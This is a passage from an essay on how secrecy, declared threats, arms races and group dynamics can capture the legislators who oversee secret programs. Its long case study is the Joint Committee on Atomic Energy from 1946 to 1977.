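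A change in an overseer's judgement counts as capture only if the program's own efforts help produce it. Officials might, for example, stamp a document secret to impress the committee or exaggerate an enemy's progress. But secrecy and danger could also change an overseer's judgement when officials are honest.

### Does a secret label make information more convincing?

The secrecy heuristic is the tendency to judge information as better because it is labelled secret. *The Secrecy Heuristic* (Travers, Van Boven and Judd, 2014) reports three experiments that tested for it. The press account *how secrecy can distort data* (2013) describes the first two in detail.

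In the first experiment, 97 Americans recruited online played a State Department adviser and judged whether the United States should support each of four foreign politicians. Participants read one favourable and one unfavourable fact about each politician, such as good handling of a border dispute and signs of being a crook. The psychologists told some participants that the unfavourable facts were classified and the favourable ones public, and told the others the reverse. On a scale from 1 to 5, support averaged 2.53 when the unfavourable facts were classified and 3.01 when the favourable ones were.

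In the second, 56 students at the University of Colorado read two real policy papers from the 1990s about a sale of military aircraft from Belarus to Peru. The papers, one from the State Department and one from the National Security Council, argued different sides. Only one carried a stamp showing that it had once been secret. Students gave the National Security Council's paper an average of 8 out of 11 for quality when it had the stamp and 6.89 when it did not.

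In the psychologists' third experiment, as quoted in *Secret Information Is More Trusted* (Schneier, 2013), participants read a real National Security Council memo from 1978 about selling fighter jets to Taiwan. Those who believed the memo had been secret rated it as more useful, important and accurate than those who believed it had always been public. They also thought the council had acted more wisely. This is the most troubling result for oversight, because a committee's job is to judge decisions. A member might approve of a decision partly because the officials who made it had secret information, even if that information barely supported it.

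The effects were modest, at 0.48 points on a scale four points wide in the first experiment and 1.11 points on a scale ten points wide in the second, or 11 to 12 percent of the range in both. *Do Intel Analysts Believe Info Is Good Just Because It's Secret?* (Richey, 2013) reports a smaller gap in average quality ratings, 7.46 against 6.93. An effect of this size could tip a close decision but would probably not rescue a plainly bad proposal. A commenter on Schneier's post who had read the full paper said the psychologists picked obscure subjects because people already have opinions about familiar ones. New members of a cleared committee may be in a similar position to the participants, since few will have opinions about a program they have only just heard of.

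The participants may have been acting reasonably. Travers and colleagues accept that secret information is sometimes better, especially when its value depends on a rival not having it. Other readers of Schneier's post pointed out that officials may write more frankly when they don't expect the public to read it, and that someone writing a secret paper can use every public source as well as the secret ones. War on the Rocks similarly argues that secrecy encourages policymakers and their advisers to be candid.

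Secret information may also be worse than public information. The Federation of American Scientists' *Secrecy and Error Correction in Open Source Intel* warns that restricting a document's readership reduces the chances of finding its mistakes. Officials may also classify a document to make it seem important. A secrecy label is therefore weak evidence of quality, and a reader who can examine the contents should need it less.

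American intelligence agencies appear to have a similar preference. According to the National Intelligence University (2023), they generally favour secret material over public sources, and their work is sometimes less accurate as a result. A career specialist in public sources makes the same complaint in the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Open Source Intelligence and the Challenges of Overclassification*. Both are insiders' opinions, and the specialist has an interest in the standing of public sources.

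Nearly all the program documents that a cleared committee reads are secret, so the label does little to make one look better than another. The heuristic would matter more when a member compares the program's account with an outsider's. Suppose the program's engineers report in a secret paper that a leak from a laboratory could not reach the nearest town, and a university hydrologist publishes an article saying that it could. The hydrologist may understand groundwater better than anyone in the program, but the member may still trust the engineers' paper more because it is secret.

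Nobody appears to have published an exact replication of the three experiments, or to have run them on legislators or their staff. The closest test on officials is *Meta-informational cue inconsistency and judgment of information accuracy* (Mandel, Irwin and colleagues, 2023). Professional intelligence analysts estimated how likely a report was to be accurate solely from labels giving the reliability of its source, the credibility of its information and its level of classification. Classification had no significant effect on their estimates. The samples were small enough that the study could have missed a modest effect, and the other two labels bore directly on accuracy, which left classification little to add. Still, people who read secret reports for a living may stop being impressed by them.

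Citizens have mixed attitudes to secrecy. *Unnamed but Reassuring* (2024) reports survey experiments in which unattributed disclosures by officials led people to infer that a military policy was succeeding. But respondents in *Public Reactions to Secret Negotiations in International Politics* generally disliked secret negotiations, especially when a government kept them secret to avoid criticism at home. These findings are compatible because people can object to secrecy and still trust the contents of a secret document.

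### Ellsberg's warning to Kissinger

The secrecy heuristic concerns how people treat secret documents, but Daniel Ellsberg thought that access to secrets also changed how people treated one another. Late in 1968 Henry Kissinger, soon to become national security adviser, consulted him about the Vietnam War. Ellsberg had studied the war for the Pentagon and for the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, and had held many special clearances. In 1971 he became famous for leaking the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the war.

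Mother Jones' *Daniel Ellsberg on the Limits of Knowledge* (2010) reprints a warning that Ellsberg recalls in his memoir giving to Kissinger, who was about to receive perhaps fifteen or twenty clearances above top secret. Ellsberg said that Kissinger would first feel exhilarated, then feel like a fool for having written about these subjects for years without knowing the information existed. After about two weeks he would be used to having it and would start to think everyone without it was a fool. Only after two or three years would he learn that the secret material was often wrong and left out a great deal.

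Ellsberg thought that by then it would be very hard for Kissinger to learn from people without clearances. Whenever one of them spoke, he would wonder, "What would this man be telling me if he knew what I know?" Trying to answer that for every speaker is so tiring that people eventually "just stop listening". Kissinger would also have to hide what he knew, so he would think mainly about what he wanted the other person to believe.

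This is one man's memory, published more than thirty years after the conversation. *Who Will Tell the People?*, an admiring review of the memoir in The Nation, cautions that Ellsberg's perceptions of his relations with others are open to question. Senior officials may also stop listening because they are busy, or because everyone around them has started agreeing with them. But Ellsberg said he had seen this change in himself as well as in his superiors and colleagues, and people seldom invent such confessions. His account describes well how a clearance could narrow someone's sources of advice, but it doesn't show how often that happens.

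Legislators may be less vulnerable than Kissinger was, because they read far less secret material than a national security adviser and spend much of their time with constituents who have no clearances. But if Ellsberg was right that people need two or three years to see the limits of secret information, a new committee member could vote on two annual budgets before becoming properly sceptical. Holding a secret can also bring prestige, even among strangers. Swedish Defence University's *Secrets confer status online* (2026) describes a forum where users gained status by hinting at what they knew about a supposed government bunker.

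The thought Ellsberg described is reasonable when the secret bears on the advice. A critic who calls a spy satellite useless may not know that it has just found a missile base. But the hydrologist's estimate of how fast a leak would spread does not depend on what the laboratory is making. An overseer could avoid much of the problem by asking, before discounting an outsider's opinion, which secret fact would change it.

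### Who declares a threat

Officials usually justify a secret program by pointing to a danger. The political scientists Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde developed a theory of how such claims work in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). They called the process securitization. Someone with authority declares that a thing people value, often the state itself, faces a threat to its existence and that ordinary politics is too slow to save it. This declaration is a "securitizing move", and it succeeds only if the relevant audience accepts it. Leaders can then set aside rules that normally bind them.

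The theory fits the February 1944 meeting about the atomic bomb project. Stimson, Marshall and Bush declared the threat of a German bomb, and the three House leaders were the audience. The leaders set aside the rule that the House should know what it is paying for. In other programs, the rule set aside might be competitive bidding for contracts, an environmental review, or a waiting period before a dangerous test.

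Governments can securitize imaginary dangers and neglect real ones, but in 1944 the House leaders had good reason to worry about Germany. Securitization theory is useful here mainly because it directs attention to the audience. A public claim about a threat has to withstand scrutiny from reporters, foreign experts and the opposition party, while a claim made to a cleared committee has to convince perhaps twenty people, who may have nobody else to ask. Thierry Balzacq and other critics have complained that the original theory explains too little about who the audience is and what makes it agree.

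Buzan and his colleagues also noticed that officials do not have to argue each case from scratch. Once a society accepts that a whole field is a matter of security, people normally assume that issues in it are urgent. A committee created to oversee such a field may never hear anyone argue that ordinary rules should apply, because that question was settled before any of its members joined.

Emergency measures can also outlast the original threat. In November 1944 American investigators searching captured offices in Strasbourg found papers showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the American project the next month, after learning that the Germans had given up, but almost none of his colleagues followed him. The war against Japan was one reason to continue, but the project had begun because of a danger that its leaders now knew was largely imaginary, and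 its special arrangements stayed the same.

### How a race changes the cost of mistakes

A threat can change an overseer's decision even if the overseer reasons correctly. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a committee must either approve a program's next test now or delay it for a six-month safety review. The design has a 10 percent chance of a serious fault, which would cost 1,000 if nobody caught it. The review would catch it 60 percent of the time, so on average the review saves 0.1 × 0.6 × 1,000, or 60. If six months of delay costs 20 in wages and idle equipment, the committee should order the review.

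Now suppose officials report that an adversary is building the same thing. They say a six-month delay would raise the adversary's chance of finishing first by 10 percentage points, and that finishing second would cost 1,000. This adds 100 to the cost of delay, bringing it to 120, twice what the review would save. The committee should now approve the test, although it has learned nothing new about the fault.

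In general, let q be the chance of a fault, d the chance that the review finds it, F the cost of an undetected fault and D the cost of delay. The review is worthwhile if

q·d·F > D

so the chance of a fault has to be greater than D/(d·F). Without a race, the committee should order the review if it thinks there is more than a 3.3 percent chance of a fault. With the race as officials describe it, that threshold rises to 20 percent. A warning that would have stopped the test before is now much too weak.

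An accident would also delay the program. If it closed the program for two years, four times as long as the review, it would raise the adversary's chance of finishing first by 40 points and add 400 to the harm from a fault. With a 15 percent chance of a fault, an overseer who counted only the delay from the review would approve the test, while one who also counted the delay from an accident would order the review.

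| Invented case | Cost of delay (D) | Cost of an undetected fault (F) | Review pays if the chance of a fault is above | Decision at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No race | 20 | 1,000 | 3.3% | review |
| Race, counted only as a cost of delay | 120 | 1,000 | 20% | approve |
| Race, with time lost to an accident included | 120 | 1,400 | 14% | approve |
| Same, but each month matters a fifth as much | 40 | 1,080 | 6% | review |

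In the last case, the decision changes because a six-month delay raises the adversary's chance by only 2 points instead of 10. The committee probably cannot check this number, since it depends on secret intelligence about the adversary and on the program's forecast of its progress. Such numbers can be badly wrong. In early 1960, American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union would have 140 to 200 intercontinental missiles on launchers by mid-1961. A new estimate in September 1961 put the number of launchers at 10 to 25. Correcting the mistake took better secret information, including satellite photographs, as well as more scepticism.

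Fear of blame can bias an overseer's decision further. If the committee delays a program and the adversary wins, everyone who knows about the delay will know whom to blame. If the committee approves the test and a fault causes an accident years later, many people share the blame, and the accident may itself be secret. A member could therefore prefer approval even when the review is better for the public.

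The argument that a program must accept more risk to win a race can be honest. Advocates of the hydrogen bomb made this argument about the Soviet Union, and people who want faster AI development now make it about China. If the adversary is close and finishing second would be a disaster, a committee that accepts more risk is doing its job. The argument becomes a means of capture when the program exaggerates the harm that delay would cause in order to escape review.

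### Discussion in a small, closed group

Members of a committee also form their judgements together. In 1961 James Stoner, a graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, found that groups of business students recommended riskier choices after discussion than their members had recommended alone. Later researchers found that some groups became more cautious instead. Discussion usually pushes a group further in the direction it already leaned, an effect psychologists call group polarization. When French students discussed politics in a 1969 study by Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni, their favourable opinion of President de Gaulle and their unfavourable opinion of Americans both became stronger.

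The effect also occurs when ordinary citizens discuss politics. In 2005 David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie gathered small groups in liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs to discuss climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions. The Boulder groups generally became more liberal and the Colorado Springs groups more conservative. Members of each group also agreed with one another more than before.

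One explanation is that members hear new arguments that mostly support the side they already favour. In a committee of twelve, nine members might each know a different reason to expand a program, and the other three might each know a different reason to cut it. After everyone has spoken, a member who began with one reason to expand it has nine, against three for cutting it, and may feel much more certain. Another explanation is that members want to look at least as committed as their colleagues to the view the group admires. Daniel Isenberg's 1986 review of the research found evidence for both explanations, with stronger effects for the first.

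A committee whose members start out mildly favourable to a program could therefore come to support it strongly without any effort by program officials. The same process would make a sceptical committee more sceptical. Officials can still influence which way a committee moves, because their briefings supply most of the arguments. A committee divided between supporters and opponents should polarize less, so the effect depends partly on whether the political parties disagree about the program.

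In *Victims of Groupthink* (1972), the psychologist Irving Janis argued that members of close-knit groups can come to value agreement so highly that they stop considering alternatives. He thought this was most likely when a group was cut off from outsiders, had a leader who made his preference known, and was under stress from an external threat. The symptoms included members keeping doubts to themselves, assuming that silence meant consent, and shielding the leader from unwelcome information. A cleared committee overseeing a wartime program could easily meet all three conditions.

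Janis's best-known case is the failed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs in 1961. President Kennedy's advisers approved a CIA plan to land about 1,400 Cuban exiles, who surrendered within three days. Because the plan was kept secret from the State Department's Cuba specialists and the CIA's own intelligence analysts, the officials who designed the operation also assessed its chances. That arrangement alone might explain much of the failure. Roderick Kramer re-examined the case in 1998 using newly available records and concluded that Kennedy's political worries, including how cancelling the plan would look, explained more than any wish for harmony among his advisers.

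Studies have supported only parts of Janis's theory. In experiments, Matie Flowers in 1977 and Carrie Leana in 1985 both found that groups considered fewer options when the leader pushed a preferred solution. Neither found that cohesive groups did worse, and Leana's cohesive groups shared more information. In a 1992 experiment, Marlene Turner and her colleagues found that cohesive groups made poorer decisions if they also faced a threat to their reputation, which is closer to Janis's prediction. In the same year, Philip Tetlock and colleagues rated historical accounts of government decisions and found that poor procedures predicted the symptoms of groupthink, while cohesion and outside threats did not.

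Members of a cleared committee therefore probably don't need to worry about getting on well together. The danger is better documented when a chair announces support for the program before the first briefing. The chair can easily avoid this by speaking last, or by asking members to write down their views before anyone speaks.

### Testing the remedies

The committee could test whether classification markings influence its members' judgement. Its security staff could retype a set of reports in one format, without the markings, and mix in reports based entirely on public sources. Members would read them all in the secure room, under the rules for the most sensitive report, and rate their quality. Another group of members or staff would rate the same reports with the markings. If the ratings were about the same, the committee would have little reason to worry about the heuristic. Nobody seems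 to have tried this with legislators. The test would work badly for reports that reveal their source, such as those containing satellite photographs.

Warning members about the heuristic might make their judgement worse. *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* criticises intelligence agencies for training analysts to avoid overconfidence, when several studies have found them underconfident. Such broad warnings may push people into the opposite mistake. Legislators who had learned to distrust anything secret might dismiss an accurate secret warning about an enemy or an accident, so a committee should measure the bias before trying to correct it.

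Committees could also bring in outsiders after members have begun to form a view. Katherine Phillips, Katie Liljenquist and Margaret Neale tested something like this in 2009 with members of college fraternities and sororities. Three people from the same house discussed a murder mystery for a few minutes before a fourth person joined them. Groups joined by someone from another house identified the right suspect about 60 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent for groups joined by someone from their own. The groups with an outsider were less confident in their answers, so a committee might think that a newcomer who had improved its discussion had spoiled it. A committee's outsider could be a scientist with a clearance who had taken no part in earlier briefings. The finding may not apply to decisions about a secret program's budget, which usually have no right answer, unlike a murder mystery.

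Studies have found that sincere dissent improves a group's thinking more than an appointed devil's advocate does. Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues compared groups containing a sincere dissenter with groups in which someone was assigned to argue the minority view. In work published in 2001, they found that sincere dissent led to more original thinking. Assigned advocates sometimes led people to think up more arguments for the view they already held. Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues found a similar difference in 2002 among about 200 employees and managers. Groups whose members really disagreed chose a more balanced set of further reading before deciding, while an appointed devil's advocate helped less.

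Assigned advocates are still better than nothing. When Charles Schwenk pooled earlier experiments in 1990, he found that people made better decisions after hearing a devil's advocate's critique than after hearing only an expert's recommendation. This reasonably supports an official contrarian office like the one Kwak proposes, provided it hires people with real doubts about the program. But most of these experiments lasted an hour or two and used strangers with no careers at stake. A sincere dissenter on a cleared committee has to keep disagreeing with colleagues for years, and they may tire of it.

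Party leaders could make independent judgement more likely by reserving at least two seats on the oversight committee for members who had voted against the program or publicly questioned its purpose. In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, people went along with a unanimous group's obviously wrong answer about a third of the time, but far less often when one other person gave the right answer. Two sceptics could also discuss their doubts with each other, which secrecy prevents them from doing with anyone outside the committee.

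## The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, 1946 to 1977

In August 1946 President Truman signed a law that created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) and the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which would oversee it. The AEC, a civilian agency run by five commissioners, took over nuclear weapons and research from the Army. As Mazuzan and Walker (1984) explain in *Controlling the Atom*, an official history of nuclear regulation, the law gave the government a monopoly over fissionable material and the plants that made it.

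At first the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy oversaw a mostly secret program. After 1954, when Congress let private companies own reactors, many of the same members and staff oversaw both secret weapons work and a nuclear power industry that was less and less secret. If secrecy alone had made them champions of atomic energy, they should have been more critical of the power industry than of the weapons work.

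### A partner in the decisions it reviewed

When the AEC was five years old, TIME pointed out that the public could not learn whether the agency spent money wisely or how good its newest bombs were. That left most of the checking to the Joint Committee's nine senators and nine representatives. No party could hold more than five of the nine seats from either chamber.

The Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations*, a 2004 study of the Joint Committee, describes the committee's unusual powers. Every bill mainly about atomic energy went to it, and no other permanent joint committee of modern times could send legislation to the floor. If the House and Senate passed different versions of one of its bills, the negotiators came from the committee. The AEC had to keep it "fully and currently informed", and in 1954 Congress extended that duty to the Defense Department's atomic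 work. The committee averaged about twenty staff, while most committees were limited to four professionals and six clerks, and it could also borrow the agency's employees.

Other members of Congress had far less information. Senator Stuart Symington had spent eighteen years on the Armed Services Committee, but until he joined the Joint Committee in 1971 he did not know how many atomic weapons the military had or where it kept them. He had asked for the seat after military officials refused to tell his Foreign Relations subcommittee where they kept the weapons overseas.

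The committee also had a form of legislative veto, a procedure that lets Congress block an official's plan without passing a law. From 1951 the AEC had to submit any proposal to share restricted atomic data with another country to the committee and wait thirty days. Later laws extended this requirement to other decisions, including long-term electricity contracts and guaranteed prices for plutonium. In an account of its own work, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1974) noted that it often waived the waiting period. Officials in a hurry therefore had a reason to stay on good terms with the committee. It seldom needed to use the veto, because officials usually settled their differences with it first. The Supreme Court ruled legislative vetoes unconstitutional in 1983.

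Harold Green and Alan Rosenthal wrote the standard study of the committee, *Government of the Atom*, published in 1963. In a 1961 version quoted by the Congressional Research Service, they called the committee a "legislative-administrative hybrid" and found that it exerted influence mostly by taking part in officials' deliberations. Craig Hosmer, a member of the committee, complained in 1960 of a "shadowy and blurred understanding" of which policies the committee decided and which the AEC decided.

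In 1958 the committee's senators agreed to confirm John McCone as AEC chairman only after he assured them that he shared their view of how to run the agency. He later sided with them against the budget policies of the president who had appointed him. It would be more accurate to say that the committee had captured the agency than the reverse. But members who helped make a decision were badly placed to criticize it afterwards, and could come to defend the program without any effort by its officials.

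### Hickenlooper's attack on the agency, 1949

The committee's most public attack on the AEC began on May 22, 1949, when Senator Bourke Hickenlooper, an Iowa Republican and the committee's former chairman, accused the agency of "incredible mismanagement" and demanded the resignation of AEC chairman David Lilienthal. Hearings ran from May 26 to August 25, according to *Atomic Shield*, the AEC's official history (Hewlett and Duncan, 1972).

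Some of the complaints were serious. Cost estimates for plutonium facilities at Hanford, in Washington State, had risen from nearly $9 million to more than $20 million. A bottle containing 289 grams of uranium had disappeared from Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, and the AEC did not tell the committee's chairman for 79 days. Staff eventually accounted for all but about four grams. The full committee held a closed session on the bottle only after a newspaper reported the loss, so even this very well-informed committee relied partly on outsiders to prompt its oversight.

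In October ten Democrats approved a report clearing Lilienthal, and, according to TIME, six Republicans voted against it. The Joint Committee's majority report, *Investigation into Atomic Energy Commission* (1949), was 87 pages long, while Hickenlooper's dissent was three. Truman thought the attack was political because Hickenlooper faced re-election in 1950, and the vote fits that explanation. However, the majority conceded that the AEC had taken far too long to discover the Hanford overrun.

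Both sides judged Lilienthal partly by his progress on weapons. The majority praised the growing stockpile and the successful bomb tests of 1948. Hickenlooper replied that progress should have been faster and that the AEC had been careless with secrets. Even a hostile overseer can therefore push a program in the direction its supporters want. The hearings exhausted Lilienthal and, in Hewlett and Duncan's judgement, left the AEC "confused and cautious" just before its hardest argument with the committee.

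### McMahon, Borden and the hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on August 29, 1949, and Truman announced the news on September 23. Brien McMahon, a Connecticut Democrat, now chaired the committee, and William Borden directed its staff. On September 29 McMahon read out a report by Borden calling for many more atomic bombs and a concerted effort to build a hydrogen bomb. This bomb would get much of its energy from fusing hydrogen, and in theory its power would have no upper limit.

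The AEC's scientific advisers met at the end of October under the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. They thought a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing a hydrogen bomb within five years, but all eight who attended opposed building it. Six of them, including Oppenheimer, wanted the United States to renounce what they called "a weapon of genocide". The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted it to invite other countries to join a pledge not to build one.

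On November 9 the commissioners reported to Truman. Lilienthal, Sumner Pike and Henry Smyth opposed developing the bomb at that time. Gordon Dean and Lewis Strauss suggested approaching the Soviet Union secretly about international control and going ahead if that failed. Dean had once been McMahon's law partner, and that winter Borden kept him informed by telephone about the committee's closed sessions.

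McMahon told Lilienthal's colleague John Manley that following the advisers' recommendations would be suicidal. On November 21 he sent Truman a 5,000-word letter, drafted by Borden, that answered the recommendations point by point. He saw no moral difference between one enormous explosion and many smaller ones that did the same damage. He wrote that catastrophe was "all but certain" if the Soviet Union got the weapon first.

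In January 1950 McMahon read the advisers' report to the committee, including their individual opinions, so members did hear the case against the bomb. On January 20 they questioned General Omar Bradley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and were nearly ready to recommend going ahead. McMahon held back because only military representatives had testified that day. The commissioners appeared a week later, and the committee was still drafting its recommendation on January 31 when Truman ordered work on the bomb to continue. Secretary of State Dean Acheson had told Lilienthal that morning that pressure from Congress made it impossible to wait.

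The committee was only one source of that pressure, since the Joint Chiefs and the secretary of defense also wanted the bomb. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) notes that Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos, signed a confession to spying for the Soviet Union four days before Truman's order. It leaves open whether the confession affected that order but says the case definitely influenced Truman's next one. According to Hewlett and Duncan, the commissioners learned about Fuchs only on February 2.

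Whether the decision harmed the public is still disputed. *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, an article about the advisers' declassified report, argues that they were basically right. But the Soviet Union tested its own hydrogen bomb in 1955, and Andrei Sakharov, who helped design it, later wrote that American restraint would not have stopped Stalin. It is therefore doubtful that there was a shift away from the public interest, which capture requires.

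Most of the agency's leaders disagreed with McMahon, so his enthusiasm clearly did not come from them. It more likely came from scientists in the agency's laboratories, some of whom tried to influence the committee that oversaw their program. Ernest Lawrence and Luis Alvarez of the Berkeley laboratory, which worked for the AEC, had lunch with McMahon on October 10 and left him more convinced than ever. Later that month Edward Teller, the bomb's most persistent advocate, impressed three committee members who visited Los Alamos.

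But Borden's report came eleven days before that lunch. In July, before the Soviet test, McMahon had sent the secretary of defense a letter that treated nuclear bombing as the country's first line of defense. The scientists gave him technical arguments for a policy he already championed, and the record does not show that anyone captured him.

### More bombs and nuclear ships

McMahon argued that the country could never have enough atomic bombs, although his committee did not know how many it had. Borden was still asking for the stockpile figures in September 1949. Without them, he cited the budget instead, noting that nuclear weapons had accounted for no more than a thirtieth of military spending since the war, but that figure could not show whether the country needed more bombs.

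The pressure continued after the Korean War began. In September 1951 McMahon called for spending about $6 billion a year on atomic weapons, several times what the country was then spending. In January 1952 Truman approved an expansion meant to raise plutonium production by half and enriched uranium production by 150 percent. Hewlett and Duncan record that both Congress and the military demanded more production in the summer of 1951, so the effect of the committee's pressure is hard to judge.

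It is even harder to say whether the expansion was excessive. Hewlett and Duncan saw the secret files but could not publish the specific numbers needed to fully evaluate the debates over weapon requirements, so readers in 1972 could see that the committee had demanded more bombs but not whether it had demanded too many.

Green and Rosenthal describe the AEC in these years as "willing but cautious", with the committee urging it on. The committee's support for nuclear ships looks more like capture. Admiral Hyman Rickover ran the naval reactor program for both the Navy and the AEC, and he spent decades cultivating members of the committee. In 1962 the committee held a hearing aboard the *Enterprise*, the first nuclear-powered aircraft carrier. When Symington joined the committee, he was shocked to find Rickover exerting what he called "the most unbelievable influence" in support of ships and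 submarines that cost billions of dollars.

Rickover had the high status and close relationships that Kwak associates with cultural capture, and he certainly meant to influence the committee, but the case for capture lacks a clear harm to the public. Observers credit the committee with rescuing his first nuclear submarine, the *Nautilus*, from hostile senior Navy officers, and the submarine was a success. It is harder to judge whether the later ships were worth their cost. If the committee trusted Rickover because of the *Nautilus*, it may have had good reason to do so at first and less reason later.

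### Promoting civilian power

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let companies own reactors under AEC licences and made the agency responsible for both encouraging the industry and keeping it safe. The committee soon complained that the industry was growing too slowly. In 1956 two Democrats on the committee, Senator Albert Gore and Representative Chet Holifield, proposed that the government build large demonstration reactors itself. Strauss, by then the AEC's chairman, wanted private companies to take the lead. The Senate passed the bill by 49 votes to 40, but the House sent it back to committee by 203 to 191.

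Much of the dispute was an old one between supporters of public and private electricity, so party and ideology explain a good deal of the committee's behaviour here. But neither side wanted less nuclear power. *Too Dumb to Meter, Part 3*, a hostile account in the trade magazine POWER, reports that members angry with the AEC usually thought it was moving too slowly.

The committee's biggest favour to the industry was the Price-Anderson Act of September 1957, named after Representative Melvin Price and Senator Clinton Anderson. Manufacturers and electricity companies had said they would not build large reactors if one accident could bankrupt them. The act required the operator of a large reactor to buy as much private insurance as it could get, which was then $60 million, and committed the government to pay up to $500 million more. It capped total liability for one accident at the combined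 $560 million.

At the committee's request, the AEC estimated how bad an accident could be and published the result in March 1957. The worst case it considered, which it thought extremely unlikely, would kill 3,400 people, injure 43,000 and cause $7 billion in property damage. Compensation up to the limit would have covered 8 percent of that property damage, leaving victims to bear the rest unless Congress voted them more money.

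This comes closer to the standard for capture, because the industry openly sought the limit and would probably not have got such generous terms without asking. But supporters could plausibly argue that the act served the public interest, because without it victims of an accident might have had only a bankrupt company to sue, and the country might have had no nuclear power industry. Congress had also said in 1954 that it wanted private companies to develop the technology, so Posner would probably not count the act as capture.

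Local interests may explain some of the enthusiasm. Green and Rosenthal counted 15 members from the Mountain and Pacific states among the 37 who served between 1947 and 1960, or 41 percent. Those states had less than a sixth of the country's population, but they had Los Alamos, Hanford, the Berkeley and Livermore laboratories, the Nevada test site and most of the uranium mines. Green and Rosenthal saw this membership as a regional balance that kept local blocs from forming, and found that geography seldom divided the committee. One would also expect few regional divisions if most members' states stood to gain from a larger program.

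People also moved between the two bodies. James Ramey worked as an AEC lawyer, became the committee's executive director in 1956, and served as an AEC commissioner from the early 1960s until 1973. His career probably made the committee more sympathetic to the agency and the agency more obedient to the committee.

By 1974 the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy was holding most of its hearings in public. In that year's account of its work, it still listed the programs it had "expedited and supported", among them the hydrogen bomb, civilian power and the breeder reactor, which is designed to make more fuel than it uses. It described its "watchdog" function as making sure that programs progressed adequately and spent public money well, without mentioning safety. Members kept promoting the technology after much of the secrecy had gone, so secrecy cannot fully explain their support, though loyalties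 formed in the secret years may have lasted and few other legislators had the expertise to challenge the committee.

### The committee and safety critics

The committee sometimes defended people who raised safety concerns. In 1956 a group of companies led by Detroit Edison applied to build a breeder reactor near Monroe, Michigan. The AEC's own safety advisers reported in June that they did not have enough information to be sure the reactor could operate there without endangering the public. The AEC kept the report private, but Thomas Murray, a commissioner who often disagreed with Strauss, revealed its existence to a House appropriations subcommittee. The AEC approved construction anyway in August.

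Anderson, who chaired the Joint Committee that year, protested and alerted Michigan's governor. The AEC offered him the report only if he kept it confidential, and he refused. He then used the Price-Anderson Act to give the safety advisers permanent legal status, require the AEC to publish their reports on reactor applications, and require a public hearing on each application. Brotherhood of the Bomb's *Notes for Chapter Nineteen* reports that Anderson made Murray a special consultant to the committee after Murray left the AEC. It was unusual for an overseer to reward an insider who had revealed bad news.

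Anderson had other motives, since he disliked Strauss and favoured public power. Even so, the episode is strong evidence against capture at that time, as are Holifield's 1957 hearings on fallout from bomb tests, after which he accused the AEC of playing down the danger. Several unions challenged the Michigan reactor in court and lost in the Supreme Court in 1961. Part of the reactor's fuel melted in October 1966 but did not seriously contaminate the area.

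The Joint Committee was less receptive to critics who questioned the whole industry. In 1969 John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, scientists at the AEC's Livermore laboratory, estimated that if everyone in the country received the radiation dose then permitted, 17,000 more people would get cancer every year. They first attracted wide attention in Congress through a Senate committee chaired by Edmund Muskie. The Joint Committee heard them in 1970, but its chairman, Holifield, sided firmly with the AEC. The agency correctly replied that actual doses were far below the limit, but in 1971 it still proposed much stricter design targets for reactors.

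Anderson had fought for better safety reviews of reactors he wanted companies to build, whereas Gofman and Tamplin threatened the committee's larger goal. An overseer who strongly supports a program may be good at correcting its mistakes but poor at judging whether it should go ahead. The committee's response to the hydrogen bomb had been similar in this respect, when McMahon dismissed the advisers' moral objections as an emotional reaction.

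### How the committee lost its power

The committee depended on other legislators deferring to it, and by the early 1970s many were no longer willing to. Environmental groups opposed new reactors, and in 1971 a federal appeals court ruled that the AEC was failing to consider their environmental effects as the law required. Critics also argued that an agency could not be trusted to regulate an industry it was supposed to promote. Some of the committee's own members began to worry about safety, and others wanted the committee to cover all kinds of energy.

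In July 1974 Symington introduced a bill to require the committee's senators to report to the full Senate on nuclear weapons and nuclear energy. The Office of Management and Budget's *Enrolled Bill S. 3802* (1974) told President Ford that many members of Congress felt "inadequately informed". The committee replied that it already published a great deal, but voted unanimously on July 22 and again on September 26 for annual reports to both chambers. The reports were to be unclassified as far as possible. Ford signed the bill in December, 28 years after the committee was created.

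By then Congress was already dividing the AEC and the committee's jurisdiction. On October 8, 1974, the House gave its Interior Committee a role in overseeing civilian nuclear energy. Three days later Ford signed a law that abolished the AEC. In January 1975 the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over safety and licensing, while the Energy Research and Development Administration took over weapons and reactor development. Holifield steered the bill through the House, which suggests that even a champion of nuclear power could see an advantage in separating promotion from regulation. The public might more easily trust a regulator that did not also promote reactors.

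Holifield and Hosmer left Congress at the end of 1974, and Senator John Pastore, another long-serving leader, left two years later. In December 1976 the campaign group Common Cause called the committee a "huckster for the nuclear power industry". House Democrats stripped it of its legislative power in January 1977, and Congress voted to abolish it that August. The committee's critics had found sympathetic committees elsewhere in Congress, which would have been much harder if nuclear power had still been secret. No comparable public campaign forced the committee to reconsider the size of the weapons stockpile.

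### The case for the committee

Green and Rosenthal thought the committee was "probably the most powerful congressional committee in the history of the nation". It obtained information while officials could still change their plans, and its demands on the executive branch made claims of executive privilege, the president's right to withhold information, almost meaningless. When Strauss tried to withhold information, arguing that he was also a confidential adviser to President Eisenhower, members fought him for years. He declined another term as chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission in 1958. The next year Anderson led the opposition to Strauss's nomination as secretary of commerce, which the Senate rejected by 49 votes to 46.

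This record makes it hard to blame the committee's support for the program on ignorance. It had much better access than the intelligence committee staff whom Sturtevant described, and it still championed the program. More information would probably not have changed the minds of members who already wanted more bombs and reactors. Green and Rosenthal believed that ordinary committees would almost certainly have invested less in atomic energy and left the technology less advanced. That counts in the committee's favour only if the extra investment was worthwhile.

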